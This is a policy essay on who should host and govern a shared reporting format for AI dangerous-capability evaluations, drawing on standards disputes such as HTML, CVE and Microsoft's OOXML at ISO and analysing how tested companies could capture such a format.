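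The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading AI developers, is the consortium closest to dangerous-capability evaluations. Its members know which tests are practical and what they can safely disclose. The third-party assessment volume of the Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how member firms bring in outside assessors where the firms judge it appropriate. When NIST asked for comments on a planned standard for AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommended an appendix with separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI, and pointed to the Forum's own reports as a record of the relevant practices. The suggestion is reasonable, because a language model needs different tests from a system that reads X-rays, but it would also make the companies' current practices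 the baseline for a standard that applies to them.

A consortium's vote does not always settle a question, as the history of HTML shows. In 2004 Mozilla and Opera, which made web browsers, asked the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) to extend HTML. W3C's staff and members voted to continue with a stricter replacement based on another language, XML. Soon afterwards Apple, Mozilla and Opera formed their own group, the WHATWG, with Hickson as editor. Browser makers built what the WHATWG wrote, and in 2007 W3C took the WHATWG's text as the starting point for its own new version of HTML.

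The truce didn't last, because W3C wanted a finished, numbered HTML5 and the WHATWG wanted one text that it could keep changing. For several years each published its own version, and web developers had to guess which one browsers followed (usually the WHATWG's). Under an agreement the two signed in May 2019, the WHATWG maintains the text, and W3C sends comments and endorses snapshots instead of publishing a competing version.

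W3C had hundreds of members, a formal process and the better-known name, but it lost control of HTML because the browser makers wrote the software. The settlement gave users a single HTML standard again and left the final say with a group whose steering committee consists of Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla.

The teams behind testing programs such as Inspect and the EleutherAI harness play part of the role in AI evaluations that browser makers play for HTML. If their software doesn't write a field, hardly anyone will fill it in. A format's host therefore needs their support from the beginning, or it may end up with a format that nobody follows. AI developers are also implementers, since they publish many of the results, but they differ from browser makers in two ways. Browser makers want a shared format to succeed because they lose users when pages don't work, but a developer gains no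 such benefit from a field that exposes a weak test. Outsiders can also test a released model and record the result without the developer's help, whereas only Apple could add a new HTML feature to its browser.

### Researchers and evaluators

Coalitions of researchers and evaluators have a stake in good records because they use them. They move fast, and they are free to ask for facts that companies would rather omit. The main examples are EvalEval among researchers and the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, among evaluators. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum.

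In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their results. It is therefore partly a reporting checklist, closer to Audit Cards than to STREAM, since it concerns the conditions of the work more than the details of a test. SecureBio, a member that co-developed the standard and tests models for biological risks, groups what it requires under five headings:

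- Access and resources: the evaluator discloses which versions of the model it could test and states whether its access was sufficient.
- Conflicts of interest: the evaluator reports its funding, takes no payment that depends on the findings, and stays free of the developer's control.
- Autonomy: the evaluator chooses its methods and controls its own analysis and write-up.
- Transparency: readers get enough detail about methods and results to interpret them.
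- Sensitive information: the evaluator may withhold hazardous or protected material, but the developer may not remove findings because they are unflattering.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants such terms to spread. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations called on all frontier developers to give outside evaluators the same access as senior staff. The letter cites AEF-1 as an example of conditions that should be standardised and enforced, and lists three early adopters: Transluce, SecureBio and METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do on their own. Transluce chairs the Forum and SecureBio helped write the standard, so their adoption is weak evidence that it suits evaluators in general.

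Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the Forum's members aren't independent enough to set such terms. Bak-Coleman describes how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, the head of one member organisation, Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and at a philanthropic fund. Bak-Coleman admits that this account isn't exhaustive and doesn't allege that anyone altered a finding. The argument is about whether a reasonable outsider would trust the arrangement, which is the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy.

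In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) reviews AEF-1 clause by clause and points out that its checklist question on employment covers whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS asks authors about the previous 48 months. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 involved an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist answer was "No". A former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and that report's checklist doesn't mention the recent job.

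The standard also has a gap on ownership, because it bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in 2025, and OpenAI announced Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over the company.

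Some of this is less damning than it looks. AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosure page, so readers could find out. But a general duty lets evaluators decide what is relevant, while a specific question about the past four years does not. The amendment would take a few lines, but it is up to the organisations that would then have more to disclose. This is the main weakness of a standard that evaluators write for themselves.

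Funding is the other problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for assessments unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Pooling would stop any single developer from punishing an evaluator by withdrawing its fee, but the industry as a whole would still have influence, particularly if its own forum chose how to spend the money. A format that depends on grants from a few donors is also vulnerable, because a decision by one of them could leave it with no paid maintainers.

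### Government institutes

Government institutes have steadier funding and no product to sell, and they can employ specialists to keep a format working, as the UK's AI Security Institute does for Inspect. Government institutes can also use classified knowledge of weapons to test models, which few academics can do. They usually make decisions as a single editor would, with a public comment period. NIST published its draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations early in 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It is taking comments on its later draft on uplift studies until 22 February 2027. Anyone can comment, but NIST staff decide what to change.

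Ten governments have tried to do this together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain coordinates it in 2026. China and India are not members. The network met AI companies and researchers in San Diego late in 2025, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what they agreed on. Evaluators should set clear objectives before testing, describe each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty and write headline findings that non-specialists can follow. They also agreed that templates help evaluators report their methods, but they couldn't agree on how flexible a template should be, given the variety of evaluations it would have to cover.

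That disagreement is what makes a format hard to design, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has so far avoided it. Its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, completed in July 2026, advises third-party evaluators on choosing tests, drawing out a model's abilities and checking for errors. It asks them to record, among other things, every change they make to the instructions during a test, why they made it and how it affected the results. But it has no common template, and it leaves out red-teaming, AI agents, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, which are the areas where dangerous-capability reports most need guidance.

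The narrow scope is probably why ten governments finished within about eight months of San Diego. They also started from NIST's benchmark guidance, which the guide builds on and links to as an initial public draft. One agency's draft therefore shaped advice from ten governments. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will next work on further practices, with particular attention to agents.

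The case against a government host is that its priorities can change with politics. The American centre that wrote the benchmark guidance began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 NIST was calling it CAISSI. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the government announced at the same time that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The international network also dropped "safety" from its name. Each change is defensible by itself. But if the British institute had owned a reporting format with fields for bias, those fields would have lost their sponsor at once, regardless of what researchers or buyers elsewhere thought of them.

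A government can also stop paying for a standard it funds. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, or CVE, gives publicly known software flaws ID numbers so that companies, governments and security tools can refer to them consistently. MITRE, a non-profit, runs it under a contract with the US Department of Homeland Security. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the list's board that the contract would expire the next day. Security teams around the world relied on these numbers, and nobody had a replacement ready. On 16 April the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract by eleven months.

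Members of the CVE board soon announced a non-profit foundation to take over the programme. They disclosed that they had been planning it for a year because they worried about dependence on one government. A Luxembourg response centre also introduced a decentralised numbering system. In May the European Union opened its own vulnerability database, which it had been preparing since before the scare. In September 2025 CISA argued that the list should stay a public service led by CISA.

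On paper, CVE had better safeguards than any AI evaluation format has today. It had a board with members from industry and abroad, hundreds of organisations that could issue numbers themselves, and data that anyone could download. But it still depended on a single contract, and the board members couldn't just leave with the list, because MITRE owned the CVE trademark. If CVE had collapsed after April 2025, the likely result would have been several competing lists, each with its own numbers, which is the situation CVE was created to end. A format's founders can easily avoid both problems if, before anyone depends on the format, they find at least two funders and decide in writing who gets the name if the host withdraws.

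### Formal standards bodies

A standard from ISO and IEC carries more weight than anything else in the table because dozens of countries have had a vote, the appeals rules are long established, and regulators can cite the result in law. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have an especially direct route into law, since their standards give companies a recognised way to comply with EU legislation. Their members are national standards bodies, with votes weighted by the size of the country.

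Formal standards bodies are slow. ISO standards typically take around three years, and CEN and CENELEC missed the European Commission's original deadline of April 2025 for standards to support the EU's AI Act. A three-year cycle would suit the definition of a confidence interval but would be far too slow for the list of settings that matter when testing AI agents. Cost also limits who takes part, since experts mostly work on standards on their employers' time, which favours large companies over journalists or small evaluators. ISO charges for most of its standards, which is a problem for a schema that software developers need to read and copy.

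The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is writing P8000.1, a standard for scoring the trustworthiness of AI systems. Organisations rather than individuals take part, and the working group approved its first draft in April 2026. Such drafts then go to a wider ballot, where three-quarters of votes must be in favour. The standard is meant to give a system seven scores, for qualities such as transparency, accountability and technical robustness, and to serve as the basis for certification. The seven headings match those that an EU expert group published in 2019. Formal bodies do their best work when they turn settled ideas like these into something an auditor can apply, but most questions about dangerous-capability reports are still unsettled.

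NIST is trying to speed up the front end. Under its "zero draft" project, which began in March 2025, the agency writes a first text and then hands it over. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) describes how this should work for AI testing:

1. NIST publishes an outline and collects comments, which become public. It took comments for the first full draft until 12 September 2025.
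2. It writes the full text and invites more comments.
3. It submits the draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42.
4. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and SC 42 takes it up, countries negotiate and vote in the usual way.

After the handover, NIST doesn't expect to maintain the document and claims no more influence than a typical contributor to a national delegation. This arrangement lets people who would never join a standards committee contribute by emailing NIST. It also saves delegates months, because they start from a coherent text. And other countries are more likely to accept a draft that its author no longer controls.

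NIST's claim is true of the votes but less true of the content. Whoever writes the first text chooses the structure, the definitions and the questions that later delegates argue about. For instance, the outline defines testing as a strictly specified, repeatable way of measuring something, and evaluation as the broader term that includes it. If delegates keep that definition of testing, some red-teaming may not count as testing in any later standard that borrows it. They can change it, but they'd have to notice it and want to spend time on it. When W3C started from the WHATWG's text, and when the international network used NIST's draft, the first author gained influence that no vote had given it.

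The planned standard is also high-level and won't define fields for evaluation records. NIST intends it as a framework for choosing and planning evaluations, and considers the field to be moving too fast for detailed technical rules. Someone who needs a format in the next year or two therefore can't wait for SC 42, but could send it stable definitions later. The zero-draft method would work for that too, with EvalEval or another group as the first author instead of NIST.

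### A neutral foundation

A foundation is a legal entity that none of the parties owns. It holds the format's name, bank account and contracts, while the maintainers still decide what the format contains. In December 2025 Anthropic gave its Model Context Protocol, a format for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, to a new fund it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the Linux Foundation. The protocol's maintainers kept their technical role. Rivals could now support the protocol without worrying that Anthropic would change the licence or withdraw the name.

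"Neutral" here means neutral between the members. Foundations of this kind usually sell membership in tiers, and the most expensive tier tends to include a seat on the board. If an evaluation format were funded this way, the board could consist largely of the companies whose models are being tested. The board might never change a field in the format, but it would approve the validator's budget and decide whether to hire someone to maintain the converters. Charitable funders could replace the companies, but then the objections to grant funding would apply again.

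The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more ambitious institution, an independent clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies select. The clearinghouse could host a format very effectively, since it could require every evaluator it paid to file complete records. But it would also have a lot of power over those evaluators. An evaluator who thought the format hid something important would have to say so to the organisation that paid and certified it. If a clearinghouse is created, the people who decide on changes to the format should answer to a different body.

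A small project can't set up an institution like that, but it can deal with the most awkward gap in its rules without one. EvalEval could transfer the name "Every Eval Ever" to an existing foundation. The agreement would leave the schema with its maintainers, state how the community can remove one of them, and pass the name to a successor if the foundation closes. The best time to do this is while the name is worth too little to fight over.

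## Keeping the tested companies from steering the format

Even when a host's rules are fair and everyone follows them, the format can end up suiting the companies whose models it describes. Developers can comment on drafts, lend engineers and sit on committees. A format needs this help, but it can give developers more influence than everyone else combined. Capture can happen in six main ways, and outsiders can look for signs of each.

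### Six routes and their signs

The earliest way a tested company can steer the format is by writing the first draft, which sets the agenda. If a draft format for biological tests has long sections on grading but nothing on elicitation, members will spend their meetings on grading, and elicitation can be left out without a vote. A sign visible to outsiders would be a first draft that closely resembles one company's existing reports and omits topics that critics had already raised.

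Staff time matters almost as much. A large company can assign an engineer to attend every call, write the text and fix the validator, while a small evaluator may send someone to only one call in four. If the host publishes the minutes, the list of editors and the record of software changes, outsiders can look for the same few employers appearing repeatedly.

A company that dislikes a field can also ask to make it optional, perhaps arguing, reasonably, that some evaluators lack the information. The format then looks complete, but the field stays empty in the records where it matters most. An outsider would see a "must" change to a "should" late in the drafting without explanation, and later see outside evaluators filling in the field while developers leave it blank.

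A company that owns a patent or trademark covering a format can block changes that a committee has voted for. In the 1990s Dell helped to set a standard for moving data inside personal computers, certified that it held no patent on the design, and then asserted one after the standard was widely adopted. The US Federal Trade Commission made it stop. A trademark owner can refuse to let a stricter version use the format's name. Two warning signs are missing patent declarations from contributors and a format name registered to one participant.

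The owner of the dominant software can ignore the published schema. If most evaluators used one developer's testing program, its default output would become the format in practice. An outsider would find that the program's output differs from the schema and that other tools follow the program's output instead.

The last way companies can steer the format is to take it to a friendlier standards body. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) summarises a model by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which companies choose the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users. The sign of this is the same document appearing at a second organisation, often one with a shorter review or fewer critics.

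Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. For example, a company may supply most of the labour because nobody else volunteered. An innocent explanation is less likely when several signs favour the same companies.

### Microsoft's document format at ISO

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerned Office Open XML (OOXML), the format Microsoft designed for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. ISO had published a rival standard, the Open Document Format (ODF), in 2006. ISO approval of OOXML would make it easier for Microsoft to sell Office to governments that wanted to store documents in a standard format.

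Microsoft took OOXML to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as an Ecma standard after other companies contributed. In December 2006 Ecma submitted it to the joint technical committee of ISO and IEC under a "fast track" for standards that industry has already written. Countries had one month to review the text and five months to vote. National standards bodies from 104 countries could take part, 41 of them as participating members of the committee.

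The usual ISO thresholds applied. Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) reproduces ISO's announcement of the first result, and ISO (2008) announced the second.

| | Needed | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| All votes against | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

OOXML therefore failed both tests the first time. Microsoft's press release *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) presented the same result as support from 51 members and 74% of qualified votes. The 74% is what remains after subtracting the 26% against, and the press release left out the 53%.

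The first ballot produced 3,500 comments, which ISO reduced to just over 1,000 separate issues. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to resolve them, more than 200 a day. They discussed the issues that national members had marked as priorities and settled the rest by voting. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough did for the format to be approved.

Critics complained most about what happened inside national committees. In Sweden, 23 organisations joined the standards body shortly before its vote on OOXML, some only the day before, according to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007). The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007) reports that the newcomers included Microsoft's business partners and that the vote was 25 in favour, 6 against and 3 abstentions. If all 23 newcomers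 voted, they cast about two-thirds of the votes. The Swedish body annulled the result on a procedural ground and abstained.

Microsoft's *Open XML*, the company's own account, admits that an employee emailed two Swedish partners asking them to take part and mentioning marketing activities and extra support. The employee withdrew the message within hours. Microsoft also pointed out that the rules allowed late joiners, that IBM had been calling the same partners to ask for votes against, and that Google had joined the Swedish body late too. Google had a commercial stake because it had built ODF into its own document software (Google, 2007). Both sides recruited voters, and under the rules, the side that recruited more had the advantage.

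Norway had the opposite problem. iTnews' *Norway ISO members walk out over OOXML* (2008) reports that 21 of the 23 members of the technical committee opposed the format, with only Microsoft and the oil company Statoil in favor. Officials at the national standards body approved it anyway, and 13 members later resigned. Checking only the committee's membership would not have revealed this problem.

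*OOXML loses a battle* (Edge, 2007) also notes that eleven countries changed their class of membership just before the first ballot. Only participating members count towards the two-thirds test. So many upgrades just before one vote looked suspicious, though any one country may have had good reasons to upgrade.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed the approval of OOXML. *OOXML Reaffirmed, ISO/IEC Reject Appeals* (Mackie, 2008) reports questions about whether members had seen the final revisions before voting. None of the appeals got the required support of two-thirds of the members of ISO's and IEC's management boards. ISO and IEC didn't explain why the arguments had failed. Six national bodies then questioned ISO's relevance, according to Mail & Guardian's *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008).

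OOXML also had supporters with no obvious reason to favour Microsoft. The US committee backed the revised text by 11 votes to 4, with NIST (2008) in the majority. Computerworld New Zealand reported that Patrick Durusau, the editor of the rival ODF standard, argued that ODF would lose if OOXML lost. At the time ODF did not define spreadsheet formulas, and the only reference for many financial functions was Excel's output, which varied between versions. A published definition, even one Microsoft had written to suit itself, would let everyone else see how the world's most common documents worked.

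Later events partly support Durusau. Joinup's *Complex singularity vs. openness* (2014), published on a European Commission website six years after the vote, reports that LibreOffice, a free competitor to Microsoft Office, could open OOXML files fairly well but still made mistakes when users passed files back and forth. The standard also existed in three incompatible versions. ISO's working group had insisted on a "Strict" version without the features tied to old Microsoft products, and had allowed a "Transitional" version for a limited period, but Microsoft Office kept saving files in the Transitional version by default. The standard also let software makers add their own extensions, which other programs could ignore but not display.

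Most of the people Joinup quotes worked on or favoured competing software, but the central fact is hard to dispute. Office 2010 needed a separate converter from Microsoft to open Strict files, and any edited file reverted to Transitional. Although the critics had won a cleaner standard, Microsoft decided which version people used.

The equivalent for AI would be a developer offering its internal evaluation log format as a common standard. Accepting it as documentation would help outsiders read the developer's results. But it would be a mistake to call it the shared format unless the developer's software already wrote the version the committee had approved.

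### What commercial conflict did to internet standards

OOXML is one case, chosen because it went badly. Simcoe's study, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012, covers committee work at the IETF from 1993 to 2003. In that period the internet turned from an academic network into a business, and the share of IETF participants from private organisations grew from about half to over 80%.

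Simcoe measured how commercial each working group was by the percentage of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net during the year before a proposal arrived. Simcoe called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio, and then counted the days from a proposal's first draft to its last.

Commercial groups might be slow because they handle harder problems. To allow for this, Simcoe compared the standards that IETF groups publish, which the organisation endorses, with their informational and experimental documents, which it doesn't. Both go through the same review, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. If commercial groups were slow only because their technology was complicated, both kinds of document should take them longer.

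Only the standards took longer. Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to a standard compared with the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which adds up to nearly eight months, against an average of 774 days for a standard. Other versions of the analysis gave between 4 and 12 days per point. The effect was largest for standards close to commercial products, such as messaging, and smallest in some of the older parts of the network.

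Proposals from academic and non-profit authors were delayed by about a further five months. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to trade. A company can give way on one standard in return for support on another, or license a patent to settle an argument, while a university researcher with a single proposal can't. The five-month estimate is less certain than the main one, because it falls to three months and loses statistical significance when Simcoe compares only proposals from the same group.

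The study shows that companies fight over standards when money depends on the outcome, even in an open body that doesn't count votes. Simcoe measured delay and did not examine whether the finished standards favoured particular companies or served users badly. The delays could even have helped, since the study's model predicts that some delays lead to better technology.

Fast agreement also doesn't show that a committee is working well. The IETF's delays came from companies that wanted different technologies to win, but AI developers may all want fewer compulsory fields, so a committee they dominated could agree quickly.

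### Who is shaping the AI formats

The simplest way to check for company influence is to look at who wrote the format. STREAM has eight authors: two from METR, two from SecureBio, two from the research institute GovAI, one from Stanford and one independent. None works for an AI developer, although company staff commented on a draft.

Every Eval Ever has 48 authors, about a third of whom list a company as an employer. Six work for companies whose models could appear in the database, with four at IBM, one at Meta and one at Writer, a start-up that sells its own language models. Two more work for Hugging Face, which also trains models, and one works for Cisco. None lists OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The author list shows no sign of control by the leading developers, although IBM has more authors than any other company.

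Author lists are a weak test of company influence because they don't show past employers, funders or who settles disputes. The organization hosting a format should publish a list of its current decision-makers, with their employers and funding, and update it whenever one of them changes jobs.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) identified 143 members of JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. Of these, 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, 55% in all. Kroet (2025) noted in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies. Corporate Europe Observatory told the European Commission (2025) that academia made up 16% of the members and civil society 9%. The Commission replied that inclusiveness was a priority and that several EU officials were following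 the work.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against business lobbying, so it had a reason to look for this result. It also had to compile the membership list itself, and its complaint that the committee's membership and minutes were not public led the European Ombudsman to open an inquiry. The 55% figure is a share of members, while national bodies cast the final votes on European standards. But the members write the text those bodies vote on, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that academics and civil society groups often lack the money to take part, or don't know that they can.

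The clearest example of agenda-setting in AI testing is the Frontier Model Forum's response to NIST's planned testing standard. The Forum asked for an appendix based on its members' practices. It also asked NIST to distinguish a model from the product built on it, and to require specialists such as virologists in tests of biological risk. The last two changes would make reports more informative. Distinguishing models from products would help readers see whether safeguards had been active.

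Its request for a "marginal risk" approach needs more care. Marginal risk is the extra danger a model adds compared with what people can already use, including tools that aren't AI. Measuring it often makes sense, since a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. But the result depends on the comparison. If developers compare each new model with their rivals' latest models, they can all truthfully report a small increase while the total danger grows. A format could address this by requiring the evaluator to name the comparison and report the model's absolute result beside it.

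The Forum also wants NIST's draft to go to SC 42. NIST had planned that before the Forum commented, so the request doesn't show that the Forum is seeking a friendlier venue.

The AI Evaluator Forum has approached the problem from the other side. Its open letter of 18 September 2026 says what should hold when an AI company brings in outside evaluators to work alongside its staff. Besides access equal to that of senior employees, the AI Evaluator Forum sets out four conditions:

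- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or pays them according to what they find.
- Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them explain where their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board. The company may redact results only for a limited time and for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
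- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that continues if they publish one.

These conditions concern evaluators, but two of them also suit a format's maintainers. No tested company should own the format or its name, and no company should be able to cut off the maintainers' pay after a decision it dislikes. The signatories, who all signed in a personal capacity, include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the heads of organisations that would do the embedded work. The letter therefore serves the interests of some signatories as well as the public's, which is a reason to have someone else check that the evaluators meet its conditions.

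### The arithmetic of a committee

Conditions like these cover who should be independent, but a committee also needs rules on seats and votes. Suppose a format has a committee of 15 people and a new compulsory field needs 10 votes, so six members can block it. Four AI developers take part, and all four oppose a proposal to make everyone report which safeguards were active during a test.

| | Two seats per developer | One seat per employer |
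|---|---|---|
| Developers' seats | 8 | 4 |
| Everyone else's seats | 7 | 11 |
| Allies the developers need to block the field | 0 | 2 |
| Developer votes the others need to pass it | 3 | 0 |

With two seats each, any three of the developers can block the field alone, but they need two allies to pass anything. If each employer has only one seat, the other members can pass the field by agreeing among themselves, so the developers have to persuade some of them in order to block it.

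A limit based only on employers is easy to get around. Two consultants who work mainly for developers would be enough to restore the veto, and JTC 21 has 24 members from consultancies. The limit would also treat some closely connected companies as separate, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. It should also cover owners, large investors and major clients.

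If a field needs 10 votes out of 15 seats to pass, missing the meeting has the same effect as voting no. With two of the eleven other members absent, the field would get nine votes and fail. If it needs two-thirds of the votes cast, it would pass nine to four, with 69%. Small organisations miss more meetings than large companies do, so a format's founders should choose the two-thirds rule and let people vote in writing.

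The first version of the format may matter most. The developers can block the change because the field stays optional until ten people vote to make it compulsory. If the first version made the field compulsory and required ten votes to remove it, the developers would need two allies if they held eight seats and six if they held four. Founders who expect a fight over particular fields should make them compulsory from the start.

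### Testing the usual safeguards

Standards bodies have rules against domination, and the OOXML case is a good test of them. In the United States, Circular A-119, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised in 2016, directs federal agencies to prefer standards from bodies that are open and balanced, with due process and a way to appeal. Balance means that no single interest dominates the decisions. Due process includes enough time to review drafts and full access to other participants' objections, according to the text quoted in Walls & Ceilings, a building trade magazine. The OOXML meeting settled 1,000 issues in five days, which probably didn't leave enough time for review.

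Under the traditional criteria of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards bodies in the United States, no single interest group may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee. On the 15-seat committee, the stricter limit would allow developers five seats, one short of a veto. The looser limit would allow them seven, enough to block any proposal. A format for dangerous-capability evaluations should therefore adopt the stricter limit, whether or not anyone formally classes it as a safety standard.

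Balance rules have two weaknesses. Someone has to sort members into groups, and a consultancy paid by developers may call itself a neutral expert. The rules also don't bind anyone with power over the committee, so they wouldn't have helped in Norway. The host's rules should bar its staff from overturning the committee without publishing their reasons.

To prevent a repeat of what happened in Sweden, new members should have to wait, perhaps three months, before voting, and no member that joins after a ballot opens should vote in it. Neither side could then sign up new members the day before a vote to sway the result.

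Publishing objections takes almost no effort. Batzner and colleagues already record dissenting views in Every Eval Ever's changelog when maintainers can't agree. If a developer's request makes a compulsory field optional, the record should name the company and give its reason. Publication won't stop a determined majority, but it lets journalists and regulators see who asked for what. A company may also be less willing to make a weak argument in public. ISO and IEC rejected the appeals without explanation, which left critics free to assume the worst.

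An open licence lets dissatisfied users fork the format, meaning copy it and develop their own version. The threat of a fork works only if people would switch to the new version. The WHATWG's fork of HTML succeeded because its members made the browsers. A fork of OOXML would have been pointless because Office would have kept saving files as before. A group of evaluators and the makers of the main testing programs could probably switch to a new record schema together in a few weeks, so the right to fork is useful here. It would be much less useful if one company controlled the database or the software.

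A developer could also fork the format by copying the schema, dropping the field on safeguards, and describing its records as compatible. Whoever maintains the format should therefore license the text freely but control the name, so that only records with all the compulsory fields may use it. Contributors should also promise in writing not to charge for any patent needed to use the format. This would prevent a repeat of Dell's attempt to enforce a patent on a standard it had helped set.

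### What developers know and others don't

Developers can reply, with good reason, that outsiders writing a format alone may demand facts that no company records or that would take weeks to produce. Companies would then ignore the format, and readers would be no better off. OOXML also depended on inside knowledge, since nobody outside Microsoft could have written down how Excel calculated its results.

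This is a good argument for including developers in the discussion, but not for giving them a veto, because knowing whether a company can report a fact is different from deciding whether it should. Developers could comment on every field and say what it would take to fill in, and a committee on which they hold a minority of seats could decide whether to require it.

The committee can also check some of these claims. If a developer says that it can't report the exact version it tested, the committee can look for another developer that has. McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM gives detailed examples of full reporting for each criterion, which the committee can show to a company that objects. If no developer has ever reported a given fact, the objection deserves more weight, and the field could start as optional, with a fixed date for reconsidering it.

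### Other groups that can capture a format

Evaluators also have something to gain from the format. Four of STREAM's eight authors work for the evaluators METR and SecureBio. Evaluators may be strict about what developers disclose but more lenient about disclosing their own funding, as AEF-1's narrow question about employment suggests. A committee made up only of evaluators would have a conflict of interest, just as one made up only of developers would.

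Platforms have interests too. Hugging Face stores Every Eval Ever's database and also runs its own channel for benchmark scores. Nothing suggests that it has misused this position, but without changing the schema, it could make its own channel easier to use or give more prominence to models that people can download from its site. An independent, regularly updated copy of the database would limit the damage if it did.

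Governments can capture a format by overruling the people they consult, as Norway's standards officials did. They may also want to protect a national company, or to keep a result from embarrassing a minister who has just signed a contract. A security agency could ask to drop a field without disclosing its reasons, so outsiders couldn't judge them. The rules on seats, conflicts of interest and published objections should therefore apply to officials, evaluators and platforms as strictly as to developers.

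## Giving the people who reuse results a say

Rules on committee seats and conflicts of interest can stop developers, evaluators or officials from taking over a format, but they don't bring in the people who reuse results. Those people seldom attend the meetings where others decide what a record contains, so even a committee that no company dominates can leave out a fact that a hospital or regulator needs.

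### What reusers need from a record

Reusers look for different facts because they make different decisions.

| Reuser | Typical decision | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether a model needs restrictions | Who ran the test, which danger it bears on, which safeguards were active, and how uncertain the result is |
| Buyer, such as a hospital | Which product to choose | Whether the system, languages and users in the test resemble the buyer's own |
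| Researcher who pools results | How fast models are improving | Settings and metrics that software can read, and which scores are averages of other scores |
| Journalist | Whether a company's claim holds up | The original document, the date, and anyone else's result for the same model |
| Product builder | Which model to build on | The exact version, the service that ran it, the cost and the speed |

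The last row shows how a record can meet one reuser's needs but not another's. Batzner and colleagues collected results from CocoaBench, a benchmark for AI agents. Two agent programs, Codex and OpenClaw, each scored 45.1% running on the model GPT-5.4. The full test cost $111 with Codex and $166 with OpenClaw. A researcher comparing accuracy would call it a tie, but the difference in cost would matter to a company about to run millions of such tasks.

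Some of these differences are only about presentation. The Evaluation Cards site shows the same records in two views. Where the settings are missing, the research view lists them by name, and the summary view for policymakers has a plain sentence saying that nobody documented how the model was prompted. So one format can serve both groups if it has a field for every fact either group needs.

### Why reusers rarely take part

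Suppose a new compulsory field would save each of 500 reusers two hours a year and take one developer 100 hours a year to fill in. The field would save ten times as much work as it creates. But if following the discussion takes 20 hours a year, a reuser who takes part loses time even if the field is adopted, whereas the developer saves a net 80 hours by taking part and defeating the proposal. Unless someone changes those incentives, only the developer will take part.

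For example, RMI, an American energy non-profit, found that developers of public transport apps were spending significant staff time on gaps in timetable data, often with several teams fixing the same gap in parallel. Each team had little reason to spend months getting the source improved when it could patch its own copy. RMI eventually brought 17 organisations together to write a guide to good practice.

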